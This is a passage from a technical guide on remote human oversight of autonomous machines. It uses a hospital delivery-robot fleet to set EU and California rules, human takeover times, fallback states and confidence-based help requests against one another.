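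A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must keep to its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must also enable it to record data on the safety decisions of its software-based safety systems, and these data must be kept for one year. Their only purpose is to demonstrate the machine's compliance when an authority requests it. They don't replace the hospital's own record of each handover.

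### AI built into machines under the amended AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main duties on providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, resist the habit of trusting it too much, and override it or bring it to a safe halt. Article 26 requires the deployer, which here would be the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

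For most robots neither article will apply directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's annex of EU product laws, to avoid overlap between the Act and machinery law. High-risk AI in products under Section A has to meet the Act's full requirements, but only a few provisions apply to such AI in products under Section B, mainly on classification and on amendments to other laws.

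The AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. The amendment that made this change saves manufacturers a good deal of work. It came late, after a long dispute, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

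The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the supervisory function described above is the main EU requirement for remote oversight of such a robot.

The list of provisions that the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to reflect does not include Article 26. Manufacturers will therefore have to make oversight possible, but neither regulation obliges the hospital to put a competent person at the desk. That duty has to come from other sources, mainly workplace safety law. The Machinery Regulation allows member states to set their own rules to protect people when machines are in use. It would still be sensible for a hospital to follow Article 26, because a supervisory function is of little use if the person using it doesn't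 know what the robot's alerts mean.

The same drafting leaves an odd gap in the duty to train staff. Article 4 of the AI Act, as amended, requires deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. But Article 4 isn't among the provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Taken literally, the duty doesn't cover staff who supervise a robot with high-risk AI, even though it covers staff who work with a robot whose AI is harmless.

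AI in a robot is high-risk under these product rules only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Omnibus clarified that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that recognises people in the robot's path is a safety component, but software that picks the quickest way to the pharmacy normally would not be.

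Articles 14 and 26 can still reach the hospital in two ways:

- Some uses of AI are high-risk whatever product they are built into. Emotion recognition is one of them, so a robot that judged patients' moods from their faces would bring in both articles from 2 December 2027.
- Medical devices remain in Section A. If a robot counted as a medical device and its AI were high-risk, the articles would apply from 2 August 2028.

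Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which may affect public hospitals.

### What standards add

The Machinery Regulation states what a machine must achieve and leaves much of the engineering to standards. Standards are voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request), its machine can be presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. An ISO number alone doesn't create this presumption. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers may for now use harmonised standards for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI in their machines complies with the Machinery Regulation.

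Three international standards come up often in discussions of autonomous machines:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 17757:2019 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, with the systems and infrastructure around them |
| ISO 18497:2024 | Partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machinery; its four parts deal with design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification |
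| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots in part 1; their applications and the cells they work in, in part 2 |

ISO publishes the scopes of these standards for free and sells the requirements. The scopes show which machines each standard covers, but not what a supervisor must see, how a remote stop must work or who may order a restart. A supplier who cites one of these standards in a tender should therefore name the clauses on these three points and explain how the robot meets them.

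None of the three was written for hospital deliveries. ISO 10218 explicitly excludes service robots in places open to the public, so a certificate under it would show little about a robot that meets patients and visitors in a corridor.

### California's limits in seconds and minutes

California (2024) has written response times into section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The section binds manufacturers whose autonomous vehicles operate without a human operator on board. It contains three limits:

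- The manufacturer must keep a telephone line open for emergency officials, such as dispatchers, police and firefighters, whenever one of its vehicles is on a public road. A remote operator must pick up within 30 seconds.
- Each vehicle must carry a two-way voice device through which an official nearby can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. Heavy commercial vehicles are exempt, apart from those that carry passengers.
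- An official may send an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area for vehicles to leave or avoid. The manufacturer must pass this instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

Besides answering the phone, the remote operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The operator on the telephone line must also have "situational awareness" of all the autonomous vehicles on public roads. The section doesn't define that term, but for a fleet of several hundred cars it can hardly mean more than a map with each car's position and condition.

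The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and a car stuck in traffic may need longer to get out. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) drafted the detailed rules, commenters objected that it was going beyond the statute. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department then aligned its definition of an avoidance area with the statute, so that the manufacturer's duty is to send the instruction. An operator can still be penalized if its cars don't follow the instruction. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the adopted rules in April, warns that violations may lead to a permit being restricted or suspended.

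All three limits concern people who contact the manufacturer. When a vehicle requests help, the manufacturer must work out a response time and defend it in the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case for a driverless vehicle to describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, what data they receive and how they are trained. The safety case must also give the average and maximum connection delays and explain how the manufacturer tested that operations remain robust despite them. The definition of the safety case sets no figure for any of these.

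The same rules distinguish remote drivers, who brake, steer or accelerate in real time, from remote assistants, who give the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, and may set it new goals or tasks. A Californian assistant can therefore give a stuck vehicle a different task, which isn't on the EU supervisor's list. A company that runs road vehicles in California and delivery robots in Europe can't assume that the same set of remote commands will be lawful in both places.

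California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* requires continuous monitoring of both a driverless vehicle and its connection, over a redundant network. To deploy such a vehicle, the manufacturer must explain what the vehicle can do by itself if the connection degrades or fails, and which staff do what once it has come to a safe stop. The EU rule for machines is more rigid because it doesn't let a machine operate without its supervisory function.

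Hospital corridors aren't public roads, so none of this binds the example hospital. It does point to a gap in the hospital's arrangements, which let robots call the desk but don't provide a way for a nurse or firefighter to do so. A telephone number on every robot and a voice link would close that gap. A 30-second limit would suit such calls but would be too long for an imminent collision, since a robot at full speed covers 36 metres in that time.

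A command to clear a whole ward would be harder to design because, under EU law, the supervisor must be able to see each robot's working area before ordering it to move. Nobody can check 40 camera views carefully in two minutes. It would be safer if the robots reacted to the fire alarm by themselves, since they aren't approved to operate during one.

### Duties, time limits and levels

The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act both mention "varying levels of autonomy" but don't number or define them. The California DMV's rules cover vehicles designed for driving automation levels 3, 4 or 5, but the response times they require depend on whether a human operator is on board. The ISO standards for mining and farm machines refer in their scopes to semi-autonomous and autonomous machines, categories that don't correspond to A0 to A3. Showing that a machine is at a given level is therefore not enough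 to comply with any of these rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the person must be able to do | Time limit for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer | See the machine's movement and working area, receive alerts, and stop it, start it or move it to safety | None |
| AI requirements due in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 | Manufacturer | Oversee high-risk AI, in line with Article 14 of the AI Act | None prescribed by the Omnibus |
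| AI Act, Article 14, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products in Section A | Provider of a high-risk system | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | None |
| AI Act, Article 26, from the same dates | Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversee the system with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | None |
| ISO 17757, 18497 and 10218 | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes them binding | Depends on the clauses in the paid text | Depends on the clauses in the paid text |
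| California Vehicle Code, section 38751: telephone line and voice device | Manufacturer of vehicles without an operator on board | Immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or move it as directed | 30 seconds to answer |
| California Vehicle Code, section 38751: areas to leave or avoid | The same manufacturer | Send the instruction to the fleet | 2 minutes to issue it |
| California DMV rules: safety case | Manufacturer seeking a permit for driverless vehicles | Answer the vehicle's requests for assistance | The manufacturer's own figure |

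## How quickly a person must answer, and what the machine does meanwhile

California requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to determine how quickly staff must respond when a vehicle signals for help, and EU law doesn't set a response time for the hospital either. A usable figure comes from comparing the time the machine can manage without a person to the time a person needs to get ready. Rødseth and Wennersberg, who reject autonomy levels for ships, offer a criterion for this comparison.

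### The time criterion

The deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the machine can reliably predict that it won't need a person. The response time, T_MR, is the longest a supervisor may need to understand the situation and take control safely. A machine may work unwatched only where

T_DL > T_MR

Suppose a machine can always detect a problem at least 60 seconds before reaching it. Nobody has to monitor the machine while the next 60 seconds look manageable. When they stop looking manageable, it alerts the supervisor, who then has about 60 seconds before the machine reaches the problem. A supervisor who is always ready within 45 seconds has at least 15 seconds to spare, but one who may need 90 seconds could still be studying the screen 30 seconds after the machine has reached the problem.

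The criterion compares the shortest deadline with the longest response time. If a hospital used its average response time instead, the slower responses could all come too late. The comparison must also hold under current conditions, because a robot that passes in an empty corridor may fail in a crowded one, where people block its view.

The criterion also limits where the machine may operate. A machine that leaves its operating conditions needs a person immediately, but nobody can be ready that quickly after an hour spent on something else. The machine must therefore keep to a smaller set of conditions, which Rødseth and Wennersberg call the constrained autonomy domain, and call for help while it can still handle the situation. If visiting hours can make a ward corridor too crowded for a delivery robot, the robot should call for help while the crowd is still building.

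Their three modes of cooperation between operator and automation follow from the two times:

| Mode | Where it applies | Who is in control | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | Outside the operating conditions | The operator, ready to intervene at once | T_DL = 0, T_MR = 0 |
| Operator assisted | Inside the operating conditions but outside the smaller set | The operator, who may leave the controls for short periods | T_DL unknown to the machine, T_MR = 0 |
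| Constrained autonomous | Inside the smaller set | The automation, which alerts the operator in time | T_DL > T_MR |

A response time of zero means the operator must respond immediately, which is possible only if they are already paying attention. In the operator-assisted mode, the automation might run without help for another ten minutes, but it can't predict whether it will, so someone has to keep watching. Robots at A3 need the constrained autonomous mode.

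Rødseth and Wennersberg put T_MR at under a minute for an operator in a remote control room for ships. This is their opinion, based partly on research with car drivers, and it assumes that each operator has at most six ships and can pass complicated incidents to back-office colleagues. They give 20 minutes as an example for a crew that sleeps through a night passage with nobody on shore as backup. The automation would then have to see 20 minutes ahead, which they think may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. At an assumed 15 knots, a ship covers 5 nautical miles in that time, so if another ship approaches head-on at the same speed, the radar has to detect it 10 nautical miles away. Having people on board doesn't relax the criterion, since a sleeping crew takes longer to respond than an operator who is awake on shore.

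### How long people take

Most measurements of response time come from studies of drivers whose car hands back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such studies, found mean takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and tended to respond more slowly when occupied with demanding side tasks.

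The spread among individual drivers matters more for T_MR than these means. Claims Journal (2017) describes an experiment in which Eriksson and Stanton asked people in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour to take over at random moments in normal motorway traffic, with and without a distracting task. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and took longer if they had been distracted. Nothing forced them to hurry, so the slowest might have been quicker in an emergency. Even so, a car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds, and a designer who allowed for the review's average of 2.72 seconds would have planned for only 85 metres.

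Drivers can take hold of the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. According to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a British government report, studies show that drivers take 3 to 20 seconds to regain enough awareness after a request to take over. Rødseth and Wennersberg use seven seconds, a figure from the laboratory experiments in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017).

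A remote supervisor probably needs longer to respond than a driver. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that situation awareness in remote driving differs significantly from that in a normal car. A driver has been sitting in the vehicle and knows roughly where it is, while a supervisor at the hospital desk may have been dealing with a different robot on another floor a second earlier.

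Experiments with remote operators are fewer and smaller. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people, some gamers and some navigators, supervised simulated vessels. Each handled one emergency that the automation detected and handed over, and another that they had to spot themselves. They had either 20 or 60 seconds. They performed worse with less time, with three vessels instead of one, and without decision-support software. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. The result suggests that remote operators benefit from having more than 20 seconds, but it doesn't show that 60 seconds is enough for everyone.

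How long the operator needs also depends on the type of command. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) compared two ways for a remote operator to move a stopped self-driving taxi about 60 metres with passengers on board. With a steering wheel and pedals, the operator could set off at once, and the whole operation took around 57 seconds. With the other method, the operator marked six or seven points on a path and the taxi then drove along them by itself. Planning the path took 21.4 seconds on average and the drive 51.2 seconds, for a total of around 73 seconds. The taxi was stationary during the planning, so the extra time delayed the passengers without bringing them closer to a collision. A supervisor who only has to choose between "wait" and "send a porter" should need less time than either method takes.

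A person can take control quickly and still do so unsafely. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a safety driver sat in the car and intervened when the remote driver made a mistake, often braking too late for a stop sign or too hard when something unexpected happened. Remote drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience needed significantly more interventions, and the number fell clearly after 500 kilometres. A hospital that measures response times only with its most experienced supervisor will get a figure that is too low for its other supervisors.

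*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a live sea trial in which five experts, imagining that they were responsible for ten ferries, took over a small research vessel from a driving station on shore. Five people are too few to establish a longest response time, but the set-up is a useful model for testing a supervisor's desk. If a supervisor has to move to another chair to take control, T_MR has to include the time that takes.

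People who are off duty when the call comes take minutes to respond. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 ship's masters in 2025 about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. For the master, the ship had been running by itself until the call. The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 for routine calls. The masters' experience made practically no difference to their estimates.

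They also recalled their most stressful call. On average, they needed 3.1 minutes to be ready and had 8.1 minutes before it was too late. By these averages, the arrangement meets the time criterion with five minutes to spare, but it fails if a master who needs 10 minutes gets a call with 8.1 minutes left. The figures come from memory and a small sample, but the gap between the average and the slowest answer is large enough to matter even if individual figures are off.

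The masters found that the officer who called them was more useful than the ship's alarms. In the most stressful cases, the officer's handover was ineffective in one out of 37, while the alarms were ineffective in 11. A supervisor at the hospital desk has no officer to ask, so the robot's message has to include what has happened, where, and what the robot has already done.

### The hospital's 47 seconds

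In the example hospital, we assume that a call takes 47 seconds from when the robot sends it until the supervisor's command takes effect.

| Part of the response | Assumed time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 1 s | Network delay, and whether the video link is already open |
| Noticing the call | 5 s | The alarm, and what else the supervisor is doing |
| Waiting in the queue | 26 s | The number of robots and supervisors, and how long each call lasts |
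| Understanding the situation | 10 s | The cameras and the robot's message |
| Deciding and sending the command | 5 s | The commands on offer |
| Total | 47 s | |

The hospital has to measure response time from when the robot sends the call. If it measured from when a supervisor opened the call, it would leave out the longest part of the wait, the 26 seconds that result from how the desk is staffed.

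Transmission delay gets the most public attention but matters least here. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies about the delay between their self-driving vehicles and remote staff. Companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst case was 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, in which staff only advise the vehicle. At 1.2 metres per second, a robot moves 36 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. That delay is serious for someone steering the robot past a patient's foot, but matters little to someone deciding whether a stationary robot may leave.

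Suppose the robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second with 6 metres of clear view, and a trolley is standing in its path at that distance. The robot will reach the trolley in 5 seconds. A command from the desk needs 47 seconds to take effect, and the robot would travel more than 56 metres in that time, so the supervisor can't prevent the collision. Hiring more supervisors wouldn't help, because a response would still take 21 seconds without a queue. To leave 47 seconds for a command before it covers the 6 metres, the robot would have to slow to 13 centimetres per second.

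The robot therefore has to stop by itself. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance is

1.2 × 0.3 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.36 + 0.72 = 1.08 metres

The robot stops after 1.5 seconds, with almost 5 metres to spare. It can also stop for the visitor who steps out two metres ahead. It can't stop in time for someone who steps out less than 1.08 metres away, and no supervisor could help in that case. The remedy is to drive more slowly near open doors. At half a metre per second, the stopping distance is about 28 centimetres.

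The desk can still decide what happens next, and other matters leave it more time. The times below are again assumptions.

| Situation | Time available | Enough for a 47-second response? |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor steps out 2 m ahead | 1.7 s | No; the robot stops by itself |
| A trolley comes into view 6 m ahead | 5 s | No; the robot stops by itself |
| A lift 60 m ahead reports a fault | 50 s | Barely |
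| The battery will reach its reserve in 20 minutes | 1,200 s | Yes |
| The robot is standing still after contact | As long as standing still is safe | Usually, unless it has trapped or injured someone |

Collisions don't rule out A3, because T_DL concerns only events for which the machine needs a person, and a robot that reliably stops by itself doesn't need one to stop. Once it has stopped, a person has as long to respond as the robot can safely stand there, rather than 5 seconds. *Physical AI* makes a similar point about robot design in general: the useful response time depends on the physical process, and slow planning can coexist with rapid corrections on contact.

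The 47 seconds come from a single worked case, and T_MR has to cover slower ones. Answers take longer when one event affects many machines at once, because their requests queue. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) recounts a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests for confirmation came in a spike, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

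According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, its remote staff answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, so their work resembles that of the hospital desk. The median one-way delay for Waymo's staff in the United States was 150 milliseconds, but this did not help once requests were queuing. A hospital should therefore work out T_MR for its worst plausible hour, such as when every lift in a building fails at once.

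### The fallback ladder

The robot must wait somewhere it can safely stay, and LEA's five-step fallback ladder prescribes how it gets there. Eide and Holt require the robot to follow the ladder. If it skips the steps and the problem goes away by luck, that counts against its record. For example, a delivery robot that stands in a doorway until the person in front of it gives up and leaves hasn't handled the situation properly. The table applies the ladder to the hospital, and its right-hand columns are an interpretation.

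| Step | What a delivery robot would do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure held objects | Keep the container locked | A damaged lock lets medicines fall out |
| 2. Announce its status | Say that it has a problem and is waiting for staff | A confused patient tries to push it away |
| 3. Withdraw to a safe position | Roll to the side of the corridor, clear of doors | Someone is lying against its wheels |
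| 4. Notify the responsible person | Call the desk | The queue starts only now |
| 5. Wait for a person | Keep its brakes on | The place becomes unsafe while it waits |

The third step conflicts with the rule that a robot stays still after contact with a person. Cruise's car was withdrawing to a safer position when it dragged the woman. The hospital should make an exception to the ladder so that, after any contact, the robot skips the withdrawal and calls from where it stands.

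The robot calls the desk only in the fourth step, after securing the load, announcing the problem and withdrawing. If those three steps take 20 seconds, the desk's command arrives 67 seconds after the problem began. The robot could instead call at the start and park while the call waits in the queue. Its message would have to show that it was still moving, so that the supervisor didn't interfere with the manoeuvre. A strict reading of LEA's order of steps doesn't allow this, but LEA is still a draft, and saving 20 seconds is a good reason to change it.

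### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is nearly always a good first step for a wheeled robot in a wide corridor. But a legged robot may first have to put both feet down, or sit, to avoid falling. A robot arm holding a load needs either brakes that work without power or enough time to put the load down.

Stopping an industrial robot partway through a physical action can create new risks, as Gill-Lakhowal (2026) explains in *Physical AI Safety*. He recommends that engineers define approved exits from an action and check whether the machine's existing safety functions already cover them. The right exit also depends on why the robot is stopping, because withdrawing its permission is different from a fault or a hazard. If a supervisor cancels a delivery while the robot is halfway into a lift, the robot should normally finish entering or back out, but it should do neither if its sensors detect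 a foot under the wheel.

A working vehicle can also be dangerous because of where it stops. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about their vehicles repeatedly interfering with emergency services. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, smoke and traffic cones. A car that stops whenever it is unsure protects its own passengers, but it can delay an ambulance that a patient is waiting for.

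In a hospital, the equivalent places are fire doors, lift entrances and the corridor to the operating theatres. The robots' map should mark them as places where no robot may wait. A robot can then enter only if it has room to leave on the other side, as a driver does at a level crossing. A robot could still get stuck in a doorway if its drive motor fails, so staff need a way to release the brakes and push it clear, after checking that nobody is caught underneath.

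Ships have the same problem on a larger scale. In a 2018 paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Rødseth observes that nobody can define a state in which a ship is completely safe from every outside force. Rødseth and Wennersberg explain that ISO's vocabulary for autonomous ships uses "fallback" instead of "minimal risk condition" because the risk in such a state must be tolerable but need not be the lowest possible. By the same standard, a hospital might accept a robot parked beside a corridor wall for ten minutes, even though it is a small obstacle to someone with a walking frame.

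### Choosing and timing a fallback state

A good fallback state is one that the robot can reach from where it is, with whatever still works, and without a supervisor's help. Pulling into a side bay is no use as the only plan, because a robot whose position sensor has failed can't find the bay. Rødseth's 2018 paper describes two tiers, which come from DNV GL's guidelines for ships:

- In an ordinary fallback state, some of the ship's systems keep working and it may be able to recover, but the state may be sustainable only for a limited time.
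- In a last-resort state, the ship can wait until outside help arrives, but it may be unable to recover by itself. Dropping the anchor or shutting down the propulsion would be typical ways to enter one.

For the delivery robot, the ordinary state could be waiting in a marked bay, and the last resort could be stopping where it is, with brakes on and a loud signal. The paper also requires a fallback action for every foreseeable way of leaving the approved conditions. In the hospital, somebody has to use the catalogue and the floor plan to write down where a robot would end up in each case.

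The robot must also know how long to wait for an answer before it acts. Rødseth calls this limit the operator command latency. It is the longest time between the machine reaching a task that only an operator may perform and its automatic move into a fallback state. To find the limit, subtract the time that the fallback manoeuvre takes from the time available:

latest start of the fallback = time available − time the manoeuvre takes

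In the lift example, the robot is 60 metres away when the lift reports a fault, which gives it 50 seconds. If the lift lobby must stay clear for beds, and turning into the last waiting bay and parking takes 15 seconds, the robot must begin the manoeuvre 35 seconds after its call. The desk needs 47 seconds, so the narrow pass in the table above becomes a failure, and the robot will already be turning into the bay when the command comes. This is safe, but the call does nothing to keep the delivery moving. If the robot slowed to 0.6 metres per second when it called, it would have 100 seconds and could wait 85 for an answer. Slowing down is often the least disruptive way to gain time, provided that the slow robot doesn't hold up a bed behind it.

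The supervisor should be able to see this limit approaching. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study of drivers who were allowed to sleep, used a countdown to warn them. The car raised the reclined seat, announced that automation would end in 30 seconds, and sounded a warning every 5 seconds. The warning became continuous for the last 5 seconds, and then the car stopped. A similar countdown at a remote desk would show a supervisor with two open calls which robot is about to stop waiting.

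A second time limit starts when the robot enters the fallback state. If that state is acceptable for only ten minutes, somebody has to arrive within ten minutes, and if nobody at the desk has answered after two, they may not answer at all. In the example, an unanswered call could go to the ward's telephone after two minutes and to the duty porter after five. After physical contact with a person, the robot should alert the ward immediately, because someone who is trapped can't wait even two minutes.

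### When the connection is lost

A robot that loses its connection can't call the desk for help. Several companies that answered Markey's office said that their cars are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road, if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. The report points out that this assumes the car can pull off without the guidance it was asking for. Likewise, any manoeuvre the hospital's robots use when they lose their connection must work with only their own sensors and map.

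The time limit for declaring the connection lost is a compromise. If the robot reacts to every gap of half a second, it will keep stopping for no good reason. If it tolerates a gap of 30 seconds, it can travel 36 metres unsupervised. If the robot and the desk exchange a signal every half second, and the robot treats 2 seconds of silence as a lost connection, it travels 2.4 metres before it reacts. It should then slow down and go to the nearest waiting bay if its sensors agree on where it is, or stop on the spot if they don't. If it is inside a lift when the connection is lost, it should leave at the next floor where the exit is clear, because staying would take the lift out of service.

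The desk needs the same timer. When a robot stops sending messages, the desk's screen should raise an alarm and show the robot's last known position, so that a person can go and look. The desk should also confirm every call automatically. If no confirmation arrives within a few seconds, the robot can stop waiting for an answer and use its loudspeaker to call for help from people on the ward.

Late commands are a separate danger. If a supervisor tells a robot to start, but the link fails and the command arrives a minute later, a patient may be sitting on the floor in front of the robot. *Physical AI* notes that a sensible target can become outdated before a robot executes it, because the surroundings keep changing. Each command should therefore expire after a second or two. When the link returns, the robot should wait for a new command instead of carrying out the old one.

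A network failure can put all 40 robots into their fallback states at once, and a plan that works for one robot may not work for 40. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo instructed its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Stanford CIS describes robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. The hospital needs enough waiting bays for every robot that might be in a corridor at the same time, and a rule that prevents two robots from heading for the same bay when they can't contact the desk.

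## When the machine must call a person, and what its list of situations leaves out

Each of the hospital's time limits starts when a robot calls or loses its connection. If a robot drives past a patient on the floor without recognising the problem, no countdown starts and nobody at the desk is alerted. Someone therefore has to write the rules that make a robot call, decide how sensitive they should be, and work out which cases they will miss.

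### Four triggers

| Trigger | Example in the hospital | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A listed event | The contact strip registers a touch | An event that isn't in the catalogue, or that the robot takes for a different entry |
| Leaving the operating conditions | The corridor becomes too crowded | A condition that no sensor measures |
| Low confidence | The robot can't tell which of two beds an order means | A mistake the robot makes with high confidence |
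| A monitor that disagrees with the planner or sees no progress | The wheels turn but the robot's position doesn't change | A wrong action that goes smoothly |

A catalogue entry works only if the robot can measure what the entry describes. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a system more autonomy only where each property that makes it safe has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a person assigned to handle escalations. "Patient in distress: call" specifies an action but no signal. "Shouting within 3 metres: stop and call" includes both, but the robot would also stop and call when a visitor shouts happily.

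*Safe-SDL* shows how to make operating conditions checkable. It treats everything the machine measures as a list of values, x, and writes each condition as a function that must not rise above zero:

cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every condition i

A robot has left its operating conditions if any of the functions that represent them rises above zero. For the hospital's speed limit, the function is the robot's speed minus 1.2 metres per second. These functions can't enforce a condition for which the robot has no data. For example, the rule against driving during a fire alarm works only if the alarm system sends the robots a signal.

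The other two triggers concern the planner, the software that chooses the robot's actions. A confidence trigger compares the planner's own score for an action with a threshold. A monitor is a separate program that checks the planner, for instance by detecting that a robot has spent two minutes in front of the same door.

### Asking when more than one option is plausible

A confidence trigger needs a threshold, and a statistical method called conformal prediction can set one from past cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method in KnowNo, a system for robots that use a large language model to choose their next step. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

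The method works like this:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, A to D. The system adds a fifth, E, which reads "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score f between 0 and 1, and the five scores add up to 1.
3. Beforehand, the researchers collect N cases, label the right option in each and compute κ = 1 − f(right option). A high κ means that the model gave the right option little weight.
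4. They choose a failure rate ε that they can tolerate, sort the values of κ from low to high, and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, rounding up. This value is q̂.
5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 400 cases and a tolerated failure rate of 15%, q̂ is the 341st value. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. Suppose the robot is told to "take this to the patient by the window", and the room has two beds by windows. If the model scores the beds 0.5 and 0.4, both remain and the robot calls a person. If it scores them 0.9 and 0.05, only the first remains and the robot drives to it.

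The set of remaining options is guaranteed to contain the right one with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new case comes from the same mix as the 400 old ones, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341 is at least 341 ÷ 401, or 85%. If the person who answers always picks correctly, the robot also ends up with the right step at least 85% of the time.

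This holds even if the model's scores are poor, because the robot then leaves more options open and asks for help more often. In one comparison, KnowNo met its 85% target with two language models, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5.

The 85% is an average over all the sets of cases the researchers might have collected, and an unlucky set could give less. Ren and colleagues allow for this by calibrating for a higher rate. By their formula, a hospital with 400 cases would have to calibrate for about 89% to be 99% sure of getting at least 85%. For tasks with several steps, where each step affects the next, they calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by its weakest step.

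In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, though it had been told only some of them. It completed 74% of the trials, against a target of 75%, but asked for help at least once in 92% of them. When it couldn't ask, it completed 38%. A mobile robot in an office kitchen chose the right plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee covers the robot's choice of a step, but not whether it carries out that step successfully.

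It also assumes the description of the scene is complete. If the camera misses a patient's foot, none of the options will mention it. Above all, new cases must resemble the calibration data. If the hospital calibrates its robots on adult wards and then sends them to a children's ward, the 85% no longer applies, and the method gives no warning.

### What later work has improved

An overall success rate barely reflects performance in rare cases. If the hospital required the right choice in 99% of 48,000 daily decisions, the robots could still get 480 wrong, and every case that needed a person could be among them. Dai and colleagues make the same objection to using average performance as a measure in general. Their example is Waymo's software recall in December 2025, issued because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. A robotaxi rarely meets a stopped school bus, so this fault barely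 affects its average performance.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) offers a way to protect the rare cases. It concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. A second system steers such a model by rewording its instructions, which usually helps but sometimes makes the robot perform worse. The second system may therefore intervene only if the predicted improvement is above a threshold, which is set using only examples in which steering did harm. Among future cases in which steering would do harm, the method wrongly permits it in at most a chosen share, α.

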